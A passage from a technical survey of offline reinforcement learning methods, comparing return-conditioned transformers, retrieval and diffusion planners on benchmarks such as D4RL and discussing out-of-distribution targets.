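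They compared this rule with guidance from a critic's gradient. An action counts as out-of-distribution if it is unusually far from the actions logged in the 50 most similar states. Three of the six datasets illustrate the range of results, given as raw returns:

| Dataset | Critic guidance: return | Critic guidance: out-of-distribution actions | LRT-Diffusion: return | LRT-Diffusion: out-of-distribution actions |
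|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 598 | 13.1% | 558 | 1.1% |
| Hopper medium | 1,176 | 9.3% | 744 | 9.2% |
| Walker2d medium | 2,282 | 5.3% | 568 | 10.8% |

The test greatly reduced out-of-distribution actions on all three medium-replay datasets, but it led to lower returns than critic guidance on all six datasets. The calibration probably explains part of the lower return. It uses the same sampling procedure as the final policy, so in similar states the evidence will also pass the threshold for only about the chosen fraction of actions. Most of the other actions stay close to what plain cloning would produce.

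Walker2d medium is a more serious exception, with a much lower return and twice as many out-of-distribution actions. Limiting how often guidance takes effect evidently does not limit how often actions leave the data. Sun and Cheng argue that it should, but their argument depends on unguided actions nearly always staying within the data.

Combining the test with a small step along the critic's gradient gave the highest average return on every dataset, by 1% to 7%. But the combination's share of out-of-distribution actions was close to that of critic guidance alone, and higher on four datasets. All the Hopper medium-replay returns were about a tenth of the reference expert's, so it is unclear how the method would affect a strong policy.

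### Guiding by the worst outcomes

A feasible plan can still lead to a low return if the environment is random. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) trains a critic to predict quantiles of the return after a plan, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average. Guidance then steers plans toward a higher average over the lowest quantiles, called the conditional value at risk.

Suppose one plan always returns 8, while another returns 12 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The risky plan has the higher average, 8.8, but the average of its worst 10% of outcomes is −20. Guiding the planner by the average favors the risky plan, while guiding it by the worst 10% favors the safe one. The user can switch between these criteria without retraining the planner or the critic.

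Gong tested RS-Diffuser on versions of D4RL with random penalties and on robot navigation through risky areas. It achieved a higher overall return and better worst outcomes than earlier methods, and it spent less time in the risky areas.

The method can also guide by the highest quantiles, for users who want to take risks. This chooses plans for their luckiest outcomes, as return conditioning does unintentionally when the high returns in the log came from luck. Neither setting directly addresses whether a plan is feasible. The critic learns its quantiles from logged trajectories, so for a plan unlike any of them, its estimate of the worst case is as uncertain as its estimate of the average.

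### Reaching unseen requests on purpose

All of these methods are designed to avoid leaving the data, but some users want behavior that the data does not contain. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a diffusion planner for tasks with several objectives, such as running fast while using little energy. The user states how much each objective matters, and the data may lack examples of that trade-off.

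The planner's "sliding guidance" uses an extra network component, trained to learn how plans change as the preference changes. To plan for a trade-off missing from the data, the planner starts from a preference the data do contain and moves the plan in the learned direction. This resembles raising the guidance weight, because both methods extend a difference learned from the data. But ordinary guidance pushes from average plans towards high-return ones, while sliding guidance follows the change between neighbouring preferences, which should be more reliable over a short distance.

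Sliding guidance works best when the missing preference falls between logged ones, because there are examples on both sides. Beyond the last logged preference, it relies on plans continuing to change in the same way, which may not be possible. For example, a robot can save energy by taking shorter steps only until it stops moving.

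## Supplying history, retrieved trajectories and past episodes

A target return specifies how much reward to earn but not how to earn it. Context can supply some of that information, such as which task the agent is in, which of the logged policies its behaviour resembles, or what a good episode looks like in that task. The context can be the last few steps, similar pieces of earlier trajectories, or whole past episodes, and the user can change it without retraining the model. But context does not add missing returns to the data, so it matters which targets each experiment used.

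### What recent steps reveal

Chen and colleagues measured the value of history by cutting Decision Transformer's Atari input to a single step. On Pong, the score fell from 106.1 with 50 steps of history to 2.5 with one, although in theory the cut should have mattered little because each state already combined several recent frames. For the other games, the longer history was 30 steps. The middle column below gives their behaviour cloning results, from the same network with the history but without the return.

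| Game | History and return | History only | Return only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Behaviour cloning with history scored higher than a return-conditioned model without history in all four games, although the Qbert scores varied too much between runs to separate the methods. On Qbert and Seaquest, the two games with targets far above the data, cloning also did about as well as the model given both history and a return. The experiment therefore shows that history improves behaviour in general, but not that it helps a model handle a target that is too high.

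Chen and colleagues conjectured that the history lets the transformer identify which policy produced the actions. Their data came from an agent that was still learning, so the log mixed many policies of different quality.

To see what this could do, suppose that half of a log comes from a skilled policy and half from an unskilled one. Each episode has six separate choices, and a good choice earns 1. The skilled policy chooses well 90% of the time and the unskilled one 20%. Halfway through an episode, the log supports these predictions:

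| History so far | Chance that the policy is the skilled one | Chance that the next choice is good | Chance of earning 3 from the last three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | 50% | 55% | 37% |
| Three good choices | 98.9% | 89% | 72% |
| Three poor choices | 0.2% | 20% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the return coverage of a target of 3. Three poor choices reduce it from 37% to under 1%, although they don't change what the agent can still earn. Only about one logged episode in 400 has three poor choices followed by three good ones, so a log of 100 episodes probably contains none. The target is then out-of-distribution for this history, even though it is common in the log as a whole and easy to reach.

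An ideal model would still choose well, because only good choices can earn a return of 3. But a real network may keep choosing poorly, because poor choices followed poor choices in nearly all its training examples. The navigation task in which Decision Transformer failed and RvS succeeded was an extreme case of this.

### Dropping a poor history

Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023), in *Elastic Decision Transformer*, let the model ignore part of its history when a shorter one predicts a higher return. They trained it much like Decision Transformer, but it also learns to predict the highest return-to-go that followed each length of history. For this they used expectile regression, as in Reinformer. At each step, the program works as follows:

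1. It predicts the highest attainable return for a range of history lengths, usually up to 20 steps.
2. It keeps the length with the highest prediction and discards everything earlier.
3. It takes the model's predicted distribution of returns for that history and tilts it towards high values, as the multi-game model does.
4. The model predicts an action from the shortened history and a return drawn from the tilted distribution.

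The two episodes described earlier share a middle state. The first earned 5 before that state and 1 after it, and the second earned 1 and then 4. An agent that has followed the first episode to the middle state would predict a return of 1 from its full history, but 4 from the middle state alone. Dropping the history lets it switch to the better ending.

If the program estimated the maximum return exactly, a shorter history would never get a lower estimate than a longer one, because every logged trajectory that matches the longer history also matches the shorter one. The program can still prefer a long history because expectile regression slightly underestimates the maximum, and gets closer to it when high returns are common, as they usually are after a good start.

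The table averages normalised scores over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with five seeds for each.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Elastic version, always 5 steps | 54.2 | 47.8 |
| Elastic version, always 20 steps | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| Elastic version, length chosen at each step | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| IQL | 63.6 | 69.9 |

On medium-replay, adapting the history length raised the model's score by 12 points over a fixed 20 steps. Always using a short history was worse than always using a long one, so the benefit comes from shortening the history at the right time. The gain was much smaller on medium data. The model used short histories more often there, but a single policy had produced all the trajectories, so switching between them helped little.

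Wu and colleagues also trained one model on medium-replay data from Ant and the usual three robots. It averaged 69.1, against 58.8 for IQL and 47.8 for Decision Transformer.

These results show better use of the logged behaviour. The program sets its target return from the model's predictions, so the experiments don't test target returns higher than those in the data. Lucky returns can also mislead the method, as they can R²CSL and Reinformer.

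### Looking up similar experience

A window of 20 or 50 steps is too short for a task with a hidden goal, where the agent has to remember from an earlier episode where it found a reward. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, keep past experience in a separate memory and look up the relevant pieces:

1. The program cuts each trajectory into pieces, usually of 50 steps. An embedding network turns each piece into a vector, and the memory stores this vector with the piece and the steps that came after it.
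2. To choose an action, the program turns the agent's latest steps into a vector too, and finds the 50 stored pieces with the most similar vectors.
3. It ranks these pieces by similarity plus $\alpha$ times a measure of usefulness.
4. The best piece enters the transformer through extra attention layers, and the model predicts an action from the piece, the recent steps and the target return.

During training, a piece counts as useful if it comes from the same task. When the agent is running, usefulness is the return of the episode that the piece came from. Similarity and usefulness are both between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a piece with a similarity of 1.0 and a usefulness of 0.2 scores 1.2, so it ranks below a piece with a similarity of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.9, which scores 1.7. On a new task, the memory starts empty and fills with the agent's own episodes, so the method needs no demonstrations.

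Retrieval can also encourage a model to copy. Logs contain many near-identical trajectory segments, and a model that always receives a copy of the right answer learns only to repeat it. Schmied and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicates, which helped more than their other safeguards.

The main test was Dark-Room, a grid in which the agent observes only its own coordinates and earns 1 for every step on an invisible goal. Training used 80 goal positions, and the agent then had 40 episodes to find each of 20 new ones. On a 10 × 10 grid, the retrieval model came close to the best possible result. Decision Transformer did not improve from one episode to the next, although its window covered two whole episodes. On larger grids, the retrieval model kept improving but stayed below the optimum. In a set of unseen mazes, it was the only method to improve over 30 episodes, reaching an average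 reward of about 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the mazes used for training.

The gains were less clear on robots and video games. The average reward was 338 on five unseen robot-arm tasks, against 196 for Decision Transformer, and 444 against 311 on five unseen tasks with other simulated robots. Most of the gain in each group came from a single task. No method improved from episode to episode on the unseen tasks, so the higher averages do not mean the agent was learning from its earlier attempts.

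Schmied and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of tasks. They also point out that predicting the next logged action does not teach a model whether the action was good. In some failed episodes, the agent walked back and forth between the same cells until time ran out.

In the grid worlds, drawing a new target return before each episode worked better than using a fixed one. For the smallest grid, the targets came from a bell curve centred on 90. Schmied and colleagues think a fixed target biases the model towards particular goal positions, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. An episode on this grid lasts 100 steps, so an agent that walks straight to a goal 10 moves away earns about 90. A target of 90 therefore suits goals at that distance, but is too low for nearer goals and unattainable for a goal in the far corner, 18 moves away. Varying the target makes the agent search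 at different distances.

Sampling helped here because the return also contained information about where to go, and the right value was unknown. This is a different problem from conditioning on a return higher than any in the data. For the robots and video games, the target was the highest return in the task's training data, so those results show better behaviour in general.

### Retrieving a state to plan towards

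A diffusion planner can use retrieval to find a destination. Guo, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, search the log for a state that resembles the current one and led to a high return, then fill in the steps between the two:

1. Find the six logged states most similar to the current state, ignoring any below a minimum similarity.
2. For each one, calculate the discounted return over the steps that followed it in the log, and keep those close to the best.
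3. Among these, choose the state with the longest remaining trajectory.
4. Use a small network to estimate how many steps the agent needs to get there.
5. Fix the current state at the start of a 32-step plan and the chosen state at the estimated position. Denoise the rest, with guidance towards high returns.
6. Take the first action and start again.

To train the planner, Guo and colleagues take a piece of a logged trajectory and fix a randomly chosen later state as the destination. The planner therefore learns to reach destinations at many distances, but only ones that the same trajectory reached. When the planner is used, the destination may come from a different trajectory. This lets the method join trajectories, but it can also make the method fail, because a similar state is not necessarily reachable. The method measures similarity by the angle between two state vectors, so a state with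 every joint angle and speed doubled would count as a perfect match.

RAD averaged 81.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser and 81.8 for Decision Diffuser. About two thirds of its gain over Diffuser came from Hopper. On HalfCheetah it scored about the same as Diffuser, which Guo and colleagues attribute to sparse, noisy data with few useful states to retrieve.

The settings for retrieval matter a great deal. The table gives scores on two medium datasets, with Diffuser's published scores for comparison.

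| Version | Hopper medium | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|
| 6 candidates, minimum similarity 0.9 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| 30 candidates | 81.8 | 46.1 |
| Minimum similarity 0.8 | 74.8 | 58.4 |
| No minimum similarity | 54.2 | 64.3 |
| Diffuser, no retrieval | 74.3 | 79.6 |

On Walker2d, every setting except the best did much worse than Diffuser, so using an unsuitable destination is worse than using none. A user with only the log could not easily find the right settings.

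The method replaces a numerical target with a state that some logged trajectory visited, so the user cannot request an unseen return. Guo and colleagues intend it to help an agent get back from unfamiliar states to well-rewarded ones, but the benchmark scores show only a modest improvement in overall performance and do not measure this recovery separately.

### Demonstrations and records of learning

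Context can also come from a demonstration. Prompting Decision Transformer (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) puts a short piece of one before the model's usual input. A few steps might show whether a robot should run forwards or backwards, which a target return cannot specify. The method is meant for new tasks. It could help with a very high target if the demonstration had a similar return, but then the user would already have an example of the behaviour.

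Algorithm Distillation uses records of an agent getting better. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history $h$ that came before it, with the loss

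$$-\sum_{\text{tasks}} \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation. This is behaviour cloning, but the history covers several episodes. Because the original agent improved as it went along, predicting its next action accurately means predicting behaviour slightly better than the behaviour in the context. On a new task, the transformer starts with no history and adds its own episodes as it goes. Its weights stay fixed while its behaviour improves.

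In one test, the transformer had 100 pulls on ten levers, some more likely to give a reward than others. The better levers were odd-numbered in 95% of the training tasks and even-numbered in 95% of the test tasks. The transformer performed better under this change than RL², a method that learns to adapt by interacting with many tasks. A version trained only on expert behaviour did poorly even without the change, because expert records contain little exploration. Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had copied.

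The levers tested Algorithm Distillation on an out-of-distribution task. The model receives past rewards but no target return, so its results cannot show how a model responds to an out-of-distribution target. Its training also doesn't determine what happens beyond the best logged performance. The original agents trained until they had mastered their tasks, so the records end with good behaviour, and a model that has reached that level has no examples of further improvement to copy.

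### Episodes in order of return

Liu and Abbeel (2023), in *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience*, combine a record of improvement with a target return. They do not need an agent that really improved. They draw up to four episodes from any log, sort them from the lowest return to the highest, and give all of them the highest return as their target. Each episode then subtracts its own rewards. Three episodes with returns of 2, 5 and 9 would look like this:

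| Position | Return | Target at the start | Target left at the end | Reached the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 9 | 7 | No |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 4 | No |
| Third | 9 | 9 | 0 | Yes |

The model also receives the rewards and a marker for whether each episode reached its target. The training loss covers only the actions in the last episode, so the model learns what a successful attempt looks like after several failures. At inference, the user sets a target, and each episode that falls short becomes context for the next attempt.

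This exposes the model to episodes that miss their target. Most training sequences here contain at least one, whereas ordinary Decision Transformer training contains none. However, only the last episode contributes to the loss, and its target always equals the return it achieved. If the user asks for a return of 12 and no logged episode earned more than 9, the training data contain no correct action for that request. The model might continue the pattern of improvement and exceed 9, or it might repeat the behavior that earned 9.

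Liu and Abbeel tested the method on D4RL and on ExoRL, which contains varied but mostly low-return episodes from exploring agents. They report that it was competitive with value-based and imitation methods, and that performance rose with the number of episodes in the sequence. Doing well on low-return data suggests that the model can combine information from several poor episodes, but it does not show that requesting more than the best logged return makes the model achieve more.

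The scoring also makes the improvement harder to judge. The paper reports the highest return from four episodes for both its model and Decision Transformer. As with the best of several tuned targets, the highest of four varying returns will be above a policy's average even if the policy never improves. This gives both transformers an advantage over methods scored by their average return.

### Memory that outlasts the window

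Whole episodes make long inputs. With five tokens per step and 1,000 steps per episode, four episodes take 20,000 tokens, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) instead stores the past in a small neural network inside the transformer and updates that network's weights while the agent is running.

For each input, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does. The memory network $M$ then takes a training step that makes its output for the key closer to the value:

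$$m_t = \gamma_t m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \left\| M(k_t) - v_t \right\|^2, \qquad \theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{t-1} + m_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the memory's weights, $\eta_t$ sets how strongly it stores the new item, and $\alpha_t$ sets how fast it forgets. The momentum term $m_t$ carries earlier updates forward. To recall an item, the model gives the memory a query that resembles the item's original key.

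Waide and Lieck tested memory in X-Maze, where the agent receives a list of up to ten instructions, waits, and then repeats them in order, losing 1 point for each mistake. With a window of five steps, the model learned to recall instructions after waits of 100 steps. Its best version, trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps, made no mistakes after waits of 175 steps, although only two of its five training runs had learned the task.

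Without momentum, no run learned to bridge waits of 50 or 100 steps within the usual training time, but with it the success rates were 100% and 40%, respectively. Recall also depended on clear cues. The agent made no mistakes when it received a number at both the start and the end showing which instruction to repeat. When it received only a single signal to begin, it lost between 5 and 6 points on average.

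These experiments cannot show how memory affects performance at high target returns. The training data came from a program that never made a mistake, so every episode had a return of 0, the highest possible, and the return input carried no information. With data of mixed quality, a longer memory would also keep a poor start in context for longer, which is the problem Elastic Decision Transformer addresses.

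On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the current state contains what the agent needs, the memory made no significant difference. Waide and Lieck used the targets from the original Decision Transformer experiments. On five of the six datasets, every version they tested earned more than its target on average, so these experiments did not test excessively high targets either.
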